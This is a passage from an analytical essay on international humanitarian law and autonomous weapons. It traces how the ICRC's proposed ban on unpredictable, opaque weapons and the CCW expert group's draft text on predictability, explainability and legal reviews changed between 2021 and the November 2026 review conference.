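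This fits poorly with other parts of the submission. The ICRC described its work on weapons as "effects-based", meaning that it looks at what weapons do to people, and wrote that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon at every stage, but does require control over its effects in a particular attack. That principle supports the requirement to predict and limit effects, but it doesn't explain why an army must give up a weapon whose effects it can already limit.

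The ICRC answered that opacity "effectively results in a lack of control" over a weapon's effects, and so makes the weapon indiscriminate by nature. This is often true near civilians, but the inference is doubtful for the same reason as in 2021: a commander can sometimes control the effects by choosing where to use the weapon. Spoljaric did not make this qualification at a conference the following month. According to the ICRC, she said that states cannot allow "opaque machine learning algorithms" to control force in armed conflict.

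### Four versions in one paper

In October 2025, the ICRC published its paper on autonomous weapons and international humanitarian law, which contains three versions of the ban. An edited edition, dated December 2025 and posted in March 2026, keeps all three and adds a fourth in a new summary.

| Text | Grounds for the ban | What people must understand, predict and explain | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
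| Recommendation, 2021 | Design or use | Effects | "Sufficiently" |
| Draft article, 2024 | Design, nature or use | Functioning, with a separate duty to predict and limit effects | For effects, what IHL requires |
| 2025 paper, part on weapons | Design | Effects | "Sufficiently" |
| 2025 paper, part on attacks | Use | Effects | Enough for a user to be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate |
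| 2025 paper, final section | Design or use | Functioning and effects | For predicting effects, "a reasonable degree of certainty" |
| Summary in the edited version | Not specified | Functioning and effects, joined by "or" instead of "and" | "Sufficiently" |

The separate passages on design and use fix a weakness in the 2021 argument, which gave no legal basis for a rule against misusing a weapon with a sound design. In 2025 the ICRC based the ban on unpredictable designs on the rule against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and the ban on unpredictable uses on the prohibition of indiscriminate attacks. An army that sent a well-understood anti-radar munition over a busy port might break the rule on use, but it could still keep the munition for use in the desert.

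In the final section, the ICRC combines the two again, calling for a ban on weapons that are unpredictable "due to their design or the circumstances and manner of use". This again raises the question of whether one bad use is enough to ban the weapon. A government drafting a treaty would do better to copy the two separate passages.

The passage on attacks also has the clearest threshold. A user must understand, predict and explain the weapon's effects well enough to be reasonably satisfied that the attack will not be indiscriminate. This still depends on what counts as indiscriminate, but it makes clear what the user needs the knowledge for. The phrase "a reasonable degree of certainty", which the ICRC had already used to explain its 2024 draft, is less helpful because it sets a standard only for predicting effects, not for understanding or explaining the weapon.

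The "or" in the summary of the ICRC's edited version is less of a change than it seems, because the ICRC had used "or" in its reasoning since 2024 and kept "and" only in the recommendations. The summary also describes opaque functioning as "potentially" making a weapon indiscriminate by nature, a qualifier that the body of the paper omits.

The ICRC called its other changes editorial, but one of them affects the case for acting early. In October it wrote that time was running out to regulate these weapons before armies developed and used them in conflicts. In the edited version it warned instead that patterns of development and use might become difficult to reverse.

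### What users have to understand and explain

The ICRC defined "understand" more fully in 2025 than in 2021. Users must know what the weapon's sensors measure and how they work, how its target profile is defined, and what effects it may have where they use it, including through errors, malfunctions and enemy deception. The ICRC compared this with guided bombs. A user must know whether the guidance system relies on GPS, which an enemy can spoof, or on a laser, which smoke can block, but does not have to be able to build the system.

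This is a good reply to critics who point out that soldiers cannot explain how a missile's seeker works. It also makes the requirement less demanding than it first appears. An officer who knows that a drone has a thermal camera, looks for tanks and tends to confuse them with tanker trucks in dusty weather has much of the knowledge the ICRC asks for.

The target profile is the difficult part. For a munition with a fixed list of radar signals, the profile is the list. A trained classifier's profile exists only in the network's parameters, and "tank" is what the developers hoped it would learn. It can learn something quite different. In Shaya's experiments, a network learned to identify vehicles partly from the ground they stood on. The ICRC did not say whether a record of what the classifier does in tests counts as a definition of its profile. If it does, the drone used in closed areas could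 pass the test of functioning, but otherwise almost no weapon with a trained classifier could.

The 2025 paper gives less support for "explain". In 2021 the ICRC included that word mainly so that investigators could hold people responsible for unlawful strikes, but it left accountability outside the scope of the 2025 paper. The only support left is a brief statement that legal reviewers need explainable weapons to check compliance with IHL's "post-attack requirements". The 2024 draft requires the user to explain how the weapon "will function", which refers to future strikes. This could mean describing what generally triggers the weapon, which is much easier than working out why it hit a particular truck. The 2025 paper does not make clear which of these the ICRC wants.

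### Blind firing and the single strike

The ICRC's main new argument is that using an unpredictable autonomous weapon is like firing blind. In 2021 it argued mostly that users could not limit such a weapon's effects. It now argues that they also cannot direct the weapon at a specific military objective. This fits a drone that destroys one vehicle at a time better than the earlier argument, which was modelled on weapons whose effects spread.

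The comparison to a soldier shooting through a wall works when users don't know what may trigger the weapon. The ICRC gives the example of a commander who activates a weapon against military vehicles without knowing whether other objects could trigger it, or which ones. But a commander who has a reliable error rate for the local conditions knows a good deal about what the weapon will hit, so the attack isn't blind merely because nobody can explain the network.

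A less noticeable argument in the paper may restrict armies more. Lawyers disagree about whether all the strikes by one autonomous weapon form a single attack. The ICRC considers each strike, in which the weapon selects and engages a target, a separate attack that began when a person activated the weapon. Users must therefore make sure in advance that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful.

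This conflicts with Wood's suggestion that a commander can treat mistaken strikes as side effects of the whole operation, which is also one reading of the Draft articles of 2023. The ICRC allows a limited exception when a commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage. If several strikes on radars are meant to break one air-defence system, the commander may count the advantage of breaking the whole system. The exception does not make a civilian truck a lawful target.

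The drones described earlier mistake 2% of civilian trucks for tanks. With 500 trucks on the roads by day, they will almost certainly attack at least one. The ICRC wrote that an attack is indiscriminate if users could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, so the daytime launch is unlawful. With 10 trucks at night, the chance of attacking at least one is about 18%, if the errors are independent. It is unclear whether this is high enough to count as a reasonable expectation. But a strike on a truck is possible and foreseeable, so the duty to make every possible strike lawful seems to rule out the night launch too.

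On this view, being able to predict a weapon's average performance does not help much near civilians, because a commander who knows the 2% error rate exactly still cannot promise that every strike will be lawful. This matches the ICRC's separate recommendation to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, but it makes the ban on unpredictable weapons less important near civilians.

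### Swarms and probabilities

The ICRC also argued that complex swarms may behave in ways that emerge from the interaction of many drones. Nobody can know for certain how such a swarm will perform, so its users have to rely on "probability distributions" based on the conditions they expect. The ICRC doubted that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects, and concluded that such "machine learning-based" weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

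As written, this argument is too broad because it would also apply to artillery. Shells scatter around the aiming point, so gunners also rely on probabilities. Armies measure the spread and account for it in their plans, and nobody considers artillery indiscriminate by nature for that reason. The ICRC itself asks users of autonomous weapons for a reasonable degree of certainty, which leaves room for some risk. The conclusion about machine learning also does not follow from the premises, since drones running on simple written rules can behave in ways that nobody planned.

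A better argument for the same conclusion is that the probabilities for a swarm may be unknown. Suppose a swarm behaves well in 99 launches out of 100, but in the other one its drones trigger one another to attack a whole convoy of civilian trucks. Testers who ran 100 full trials would have a 37% chance of never seeing this failure. They would need about 300 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, and the enemy could still create conditions that none of the trials included. Without a fixed limit on the number of strikes, a commander may have no sound basis for estimating the worst result.

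In the final section, the ICRC named weapons that incorporate machine learning, "along with certain swarm technologies", as likely to have unpredictable effects. This wording is stronger than the "perhaps" of May 2023, and "incorporate" covers a classifier that stopped learning before launch. But the edited summary's example of opacity is machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after activation, which such a classifier does not do. The ICRC has therefore moved closer to including these classifiers in the ban but has not definitely included them.

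Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal in August 2026 (Fortune, 25 August 2026). They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting people. Their text, published by the ICRC, does not mention unpredictable weapons or machine learning, although they said their fundamental concerns had not changed. They asked states to begin the negotiations they had previously wanted finished by 2026. The CCW talks ended in November with a commitment to develop rules by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

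### The General Assembly votes

Resolutions on autonomous weapons won large majorities in the UN General Assembly's First Committee every year from 2023 to 2026. Stop Killer Robots reported the vote counts for the first three years in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and its account of the 2025 vote.

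| First Committee vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | The Secretary-General should collect views and report |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | All states should hold talks in New York in 2025 |
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | The CCW should complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations |

Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that the number in favour rose to 163 in October 2026. Small changes from year to year may reflect only which delegations were present. In 2024, for example, the total grew from 161 in the committee to 166 in the full Assembly, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The full Assembly's total in 2023 was 152.

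The resolutions of 2023 to 2025 asked mainly for reports and talks, so a government could support them without accepting a ban on unpredictable weapons. Austria, Mexico, the Philippines and 18 other states introduced the draft of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2025), which lists dangers including an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. Miscalculation is the closest of these to the ICRC's concern about unpredictable weapons, but a government can misjudge an opponent even when every weapon works as expected.

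The voting records also suggest that states could support the resolutions without supporting new law. Russia and Belarus voted against in both 2023 and 2024, and China abstained both times. India voted against in 2023 and abstained in 2024, according to the United Nations and Human Rights Watch (2024). The United States, the United Kingdom and the other four original sponsors of the Draft articles are not listed as opposing or abstaining in either year, so they presumably voted in favour. Yet the Draft articles would have created no new legal obligation and would have allowed an opaque weapon if people could anticipate and control its effects.

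## The Geneva expert group's text and the decision of November 2026

At their 2023 meeting the CCW's parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let governments work on the same document whether or not they wanted a treaty. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group and wrote the draft, known as the rolling text because he revised it from session to session. He counted 30 days of formal meetings over three years, besides many informal ones, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026.

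The early versions were divided into "boxes", one for each subject. Reaching Critical Will lists a text of 26 November 2024, new versions of three boxes in March 2025, a full update on 12 May and two more versions of Box I that September. Much of this work went into defining the weapon. The US Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that in November 2024 the group had provisionally agreed to call it an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. Ten months later, delegations were still discussing new wording from the ICRC on the weapon's critical functions, according to Varella (2025) in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

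### The December 2025 version

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, contains two prohibitions that cover roughly the same ground as the ICRC's recommended ban on unpredictable weapons. One bans "in all circumstances" the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot otherwise comply with IHL. The other bans the use of weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances.

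Of the ICRC's three verbs, only "predicted" had an equivalent in the ban. The 2023 chair's draft used "anticipated and controlled", the wording of the Draft articles. "Limited" is closer than "controlled" to the existing rule on indiscriminate attacks, which covers effects that an attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Like that rule, the December ban sets its threshold by referring back to the law.

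Because the second ban refers to circumstances, it regulates attacks, while the first covers weapons that are unlawful in all circumstances. The ICRC had already made this distinction in its 2025 paper. The distinction avoids an odd result of the 2021 sentence, under which one commander's recklessness might have outlawed an otherwise lawful weapon.

The drawback is that fewer weapons go out of service. Suppose an army has a drone whose image classifier no longer learns, and nobody has measured the classifier's error rate near a certain town. The second ban forbids launching the drone there. But the army can keep it, buy more and fly them over an empty desert, because they are capable of some lawful use.

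A separate clause would have stopped states from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that "cannot be used in compliance with IHL", apart from a minimum number for training and countermeasures. Read literally, this is the high threshold that the United States and five other states had proposed in 2022, and it would not cover a weapon with even one lawful use.

Below the bans, the text listed measures that states "should" take to keep human judgement and control over the weapon. Those responsible for using it should be able to anticipate and control its effects "adequately", partly by limiting targets, duration, area and the number of strikes. States should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

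This clause is the only mention of machine learning in the December text, and its "should" makes it a recommendation rather than a requirement. It covers a drone that keeps learning in flight, the clearest candidate for the ICRC's ban, but not a classifier that stopped learning before launch, however opaque.

Another measure in the December text would settle a difference between the two main drafts of 2023. Draft Protocol VI required that a person be able to abort the attack, so a drone without a radio link would have been unlawful. Under the December measure, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. An army that removed the radio link to avoid jamming could apparently comply by fitting a timer.

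Under the expert group's text, states should use testing, realistic simulations, guidance and training throughout a weapon's life cycle to ensure that people understand its capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. An officer can gain this understanding from trial results without knowing anything about the network's settings.

The expert group's text had no counterpart to the Red Cross's criterion that a weapon's effects can be explained. It provided that states "must" have effective ways to investigate incidents that may involve violations, but no clause required them to build the weapon so that investigators could find out why it struck a particular truck. The Draft articles had the same gap.

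The text also used "should" for legal reviews, even though Additional Protocol I already obliges its parties to carry them out. Under the text, states should also review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. This would often include retraining a classifier between missions.

### Predictability returns as a design requirement

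In den Bosch presented his changes to observers online on 28 January 2026. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) describes the mood as cautiously optimistic, with remaining concerns. After a session in March, he issued another rolling text on 5 June, and on 7 July he turned it into a draft of the group's final report.

The July draft kept the ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. It also included a clause on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which the December text had lacked. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), this clause concerned the weapon's "operation and functioning", and the functions that identify, select and engage targets had to be "adequately predictable and reliable".

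The ICRC's redrafts since 2024 had also included tests of both functioning and effects, but they banned a weapon that failed either one. The July draft made only the effects test a prohibition. The functioning test was a requirement that states had to meet during development and use, much like the duties that France, Germany and five other states had proposed in 2022.

The ICRC accepted this arrangement, at least as a starting point. It wrote that the two clauses together put into practice the existing rules on indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks, and it listed them among the provisions that states had to retain. It called the whole set of elements a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty, and wanted the talks held in 2027.

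The paper proposed exact wording for two additions. One would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Neither addition included the Red Cross's recommended ban on unpredictable weapons.

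The chair had removed that limit since December, though the December wording was already loose. It restricted use to "military objects", without "by nature", and a civilian bus carrying soldiers is arguably a military object. But "objects" seems to exclude people, so the deleted wording may also have given some support to the ICRC's other proposed ban, on autonomous weapons that target people.

The ICRC still wanted to ban unpredictable weapons. It referred readers to its 2025 paper for the further rules a treaty would need. It had probably concluded that the group was close to the part of the ban that existing law supports, and that the lack of a prohibition on targeting people was the more serious gap.

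### "Explainable" comes out

The group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the second day, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch called the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations a valuable framework (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026).

The delegations debated the predictability clause on 2 September. By then In den Bosch had offered further suggestions on the wording and had apparently dropped the qualifier "adequately", because Singapore asked him to reinstate it. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records several positions:

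- Mexico welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability as a foundation for human control and accountability. Peru also wanted to keep all of them, along with reliability.
- Ukraine, a country at war, supported predictability and reliability as "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user would want a weapon to have them.
- Australia could accept the terms with a qualifier such as "adequately". What mattered, it argued, was that the weapon be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its functioning and effects within the law.
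- Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking what standard of predictability the clause set.

Australia's formula is a reasonable answer to how much predictability is sufficient, though an engineer could not work out from it what to build. Under the formula, the predictability required depends on what a commander has to decide, so the same drone might need more testing for a launch near a town than for one over open sea.

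The British position was the most surprising, because in 2022 and 2023 the United Kingdom had sponsored texts that left out any duty to build explainable weapons. Its delegate now suggested that part of the clause should focus on making the weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs "explainable to those making decisions" about its development and use. She objected to the word "traceable", which she said engineers use for the ability to reconstruct a system's data and decision logic, not for tracing a strike to a responsible person. Since that meaning is close to explainability, she proposed keeping only "explainable".

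The chair did the reverse in the revised draft he circulated on the morning of 3 September, which still required the weapon to be predictable, reliable and traceable, but no longer explainable. According to that morning's United Nations transcript, he told delegations that some of them did not regard these words as agreed terms of IHL, so he had added some clarification of what the concepts required in this context. He did not explain why "explainable" in particular was removed, and the transcript does not name a government that asked for its removal.

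Chile recorded its concern that afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript. Stop Killer Robots said it did not see why explainability had been removed, because explainability had always been among the measures that ensure people understand a weapon well enough. A speaker from Nottingham University proposed definitions for all four words. The speaker defined traceability as recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and explainability as understanding them under foreseeable conditions.

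If traceability has only the meaning that Nottingham proposed, the deletion matters a good deal. Suppose a drone destroys a tanker truck. Its log might contain the camera image, the classifier's output ("tank, 93%") and the time of launch. Investigators could then rule out a wrong order or a broken sensor, but they would still not know which features of the truck misled the software, or which other trucks would do the same. On the British reading, traceability includes the decision logic, so a state might have to provide some of that information too. The remaining requirement is less clear than the deleted one, because governments can read it either way.

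The chair also slightly weakened the clause on understanding. He said understanding is hard to guarantee, so the text would only ensure that a weapon "can be understood". This is a fair point, because no state can promise that every officer grasps what the training covers. The change also makes the clause more of a design rule, since an army must have a weapon that its staff are able to understand.

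| Subject | 18 December 2025 | 7 July 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting effects | Ban on use if people cannot anticipate and limit them | The same ban | Ban under dispute |
| Predictable functioning | No clause | Requirement, with "adequately" | Requirement kept |
| Understanding | States should ensure it through tests and training | Duties on testing and evaluation | People must be able to understand the weapon |
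| Explaining | No clause | Requirement | Deleted |
| Tracing | No clause | Requirement | Requirement kept |
| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Clause kept | Deleted |

The change in the last row drew the most regret. In den Bosch said some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties, so he removed the clause. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Germany and New Zealand expressed regret or concern. Germany said it still considered the subject "an integral part" of any future negotiations. The remaining bans concerned only use. The ICRC had made the same complaint about the group's report in 2023.

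### The dispute over the ban and the reviews

Later that afternoon the group went through the draft paragraph by paragraph. Russia wanted to replace "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" with "must not be used", and called this a matter of style. In den Bosch agreed that the meaning would hardly change. Norway largely conceded this but wanted to keep "prohibited" because it reflected the two-tier approach. Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru supported Norway, and several of them pointed out that the CCW's preamble already mentions prohibition.

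India also favoured deleting "in all circumstances", though it said it would be flexible. Russia's argument was about style, but the phrase also has legal content, because the paragraph concerns weapons that are unlawful by nature, which no commander may use anywhere.

Russia also proposed adding two sentences from the group's 2019 report to the ban on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit. Under those sentences, states must consider risks such as unintended engagements, loss of control, and acquisition by terrorists when they design, test and deploy the weapons. An unintended engagement is close to what the ICRC means by an unpredictable effect. But a government can consider a risk and accept it, which the ban does not allow. Putting the ban and the duty to consider risks in one paragraph would have made it easier to read the ban as one more factor to weigh.

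The United States said it had "technical concerns" about the same ban and the one after it, on attacks against civilians, and would suggest significant changes. It also said that the two bans overlapped with other paragraphs, and asked what had been insufficient about language the group had agreed before. In 2023 the United States had itself sponsored a clause on effects that people can anticipate and control, but the articles containing it expressly created no new obligation, whereas a sentence beginning "it is prohibited" could create one in a text that might become a treaty. The chair postponed both paragraphs, so the ban closest to the ICRC's was still unsettled on the evening before the group adopted its report.

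The paragraph on legal reviews also drew objections. The United States could not accept the clause on reviewing modified weapons and wanted to delete "must" from the opening words. Russia called one of the clauses redundant. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, objected to wording taken from it. Brazil considered the paragraph "absolutely central" and recalled that the United States had earlier offered alternative language.

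The clause on modifications is probably the most useful part of the paragraph for weapons that learn, because a state that reviews a drone once and then retrains its classifier every week will soon be using software that no reviewer has seen. The United Kingdom had suggested a threshold of "material" impact, a standard weapons reviewers already know, and the chair adopted "material" throughout the text in place of vaguer words such as "substantially".

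The delegations also differed over testing. Mexico wanted realistic simulations that reproduce the unpredictability of combat, and accepted an ICRC proposal to add that tests should be representative. The United Kingdom wanted the text to call for simulations only "when necessary", since there may be other ways to establish how a weapon performs. The ICRC's proposal matters because a weapon can pass tests that do not represent the place where an army will use it, and still perform badly there. Liu and colleagues found this weakness in their radar experiments, where accuracy collapsed at new kinds of site.

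### What the group adopted

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The next day, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had agreed (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

In den Bosch described the result to the preparatory committee the following week. He said the elements included a definition, prohibitions and regulations based on IHL, a requirement of control and human judgement, and measures on responsibility. He also listed measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and "anticipated effects" in different circumstances. He did not mention a ban on weapons that nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

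Austria told the committee that the outcome was well below its expectations. It complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought "partly fundamental changes" to the table at the last minute. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, counted three governments with ten or more interventions in the session by the morning of the last day: Russia, the United States and South Korea. Frequent interventions are not evidence of obstruction, since South Korea had been ready to accept the chair's text as it stood.

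Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the final report did not "fully reflect the breadth of progress" the group had made, but that it was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. These judgements are compatible if the report is a first draft that states can improve, but harder to reconcile if states later treat it as the most that everyone will accept.

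The international lawyer Aurel Sari examined the definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). He called the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but argued that its consensus left key questions unresolved. Under the definition, an autonomous weapon consists of weapons and other technology "operating together" and must be "capable" of finding, choosing and attacking a target by itself, "in a way that results in loss of life".

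Earlier drafts used the terms "integrated" or "functionally integrated" combination. Sari explains that under this wording, a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to operate. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station would not count as part of the weapon. The chair maintained that the new phrase meant the same and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. Sari doubts this. In a network, one sensor may find a possible target, a separate program may confirm it and any of several launchers may strike. These roles can change from one mission to the next, so what counts as the weapon "cannot necessarily be determined in advance".

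This matters for predictability because reviewers need to know what they are testing. For example, a network with five sensors, three analysis programs and four launchers can form 60 different chains with one of each. Reviewing one chain may reveal little about another in which a different sensor feeds the same program, just as testing one drone may reveal little about a swarm. Sari adds that "capable" could extend the definition to equipment that merely might contribute to an attack, and that states might then have to review such equipment under Article 36. He does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but it is unclear whether governments intended it.

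The phrase about loss of life may narrow the definition in another way. The December text expressly included weapons that could be used without killing anyone, for instance to destroy objects. The adopted sentence surely covers a drone that hunts tanks, since it can kill the crew, but might not cover a gun that can only shoot down incoming missiles.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The report recommended that the parties to the CCW, at its Seventh Review Conference, consider and endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the group would continue. The chair had left it to the conference to choose between negotiating a treaty and holding further discussions.

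At the end of 2025, Automated Decision Research counted 46 states that backed the rolling text as a basis for negotiations. By 4 September 2026, it counted 76. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. But these states had endorsed versions dating from May 2025 to the start of the last session, so they had not endorsed the deletions made during that session. Many had also taken little part in the drafting. In March 2026, only 26 countries made five or more statements, and eight of those opposed a binding instrument.

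The main positions were clear by the September preparatory meeting. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that "another deliberative mandate" would not settle the issues left over from the group's last week. The United Kingdom and China each called for a new mandate that all parties could accept, without asking for a treaty.

Russia welcomed the report and wanted the group to continue. But it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions, and held that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It also expected autonomous weapons to bring large advantages, even from the point of view of IHL. Russia's acceptance of a text with prohibitions is consistent with these positions if the prohibitions only repeat existing law.

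The United States had taken a more favourable view of the text, and its reservations concerned legal accuracy. On 3 September it said the draft seemed to reflect both prohibitions and regulation, and to offer a robust enough basis "to move the conversation forward", which is a much smaller commitment than negotiating a protocol.

The conference met in Geneva in the week of 16 November 2026. By its midpoint, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference decides by consensus, so their support was not enough. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes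 this failure to American and Russian opposition.

The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reports that on 20 November the conference decided that the expert group would keep drafting a document of rules until 2028. Whether the document should be legally binding will depend on what the group recommends. The decision fell short of what the ICRC had urged in August, which was a mandate to negotiate a treaty in 2027.

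The mandate goes a little further than the previous one, under which the group was to formulate only the elements of an instrument. The group still adopts its recommendations by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028, as they blocked the negotiating mandate in 2026.

The wording can also still change. When Chile accepted the September text without the word "explainable", it called the text a starting point and not an arrival point, and it can ask for the word again. The United States and Russia can renew their objections to the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit.
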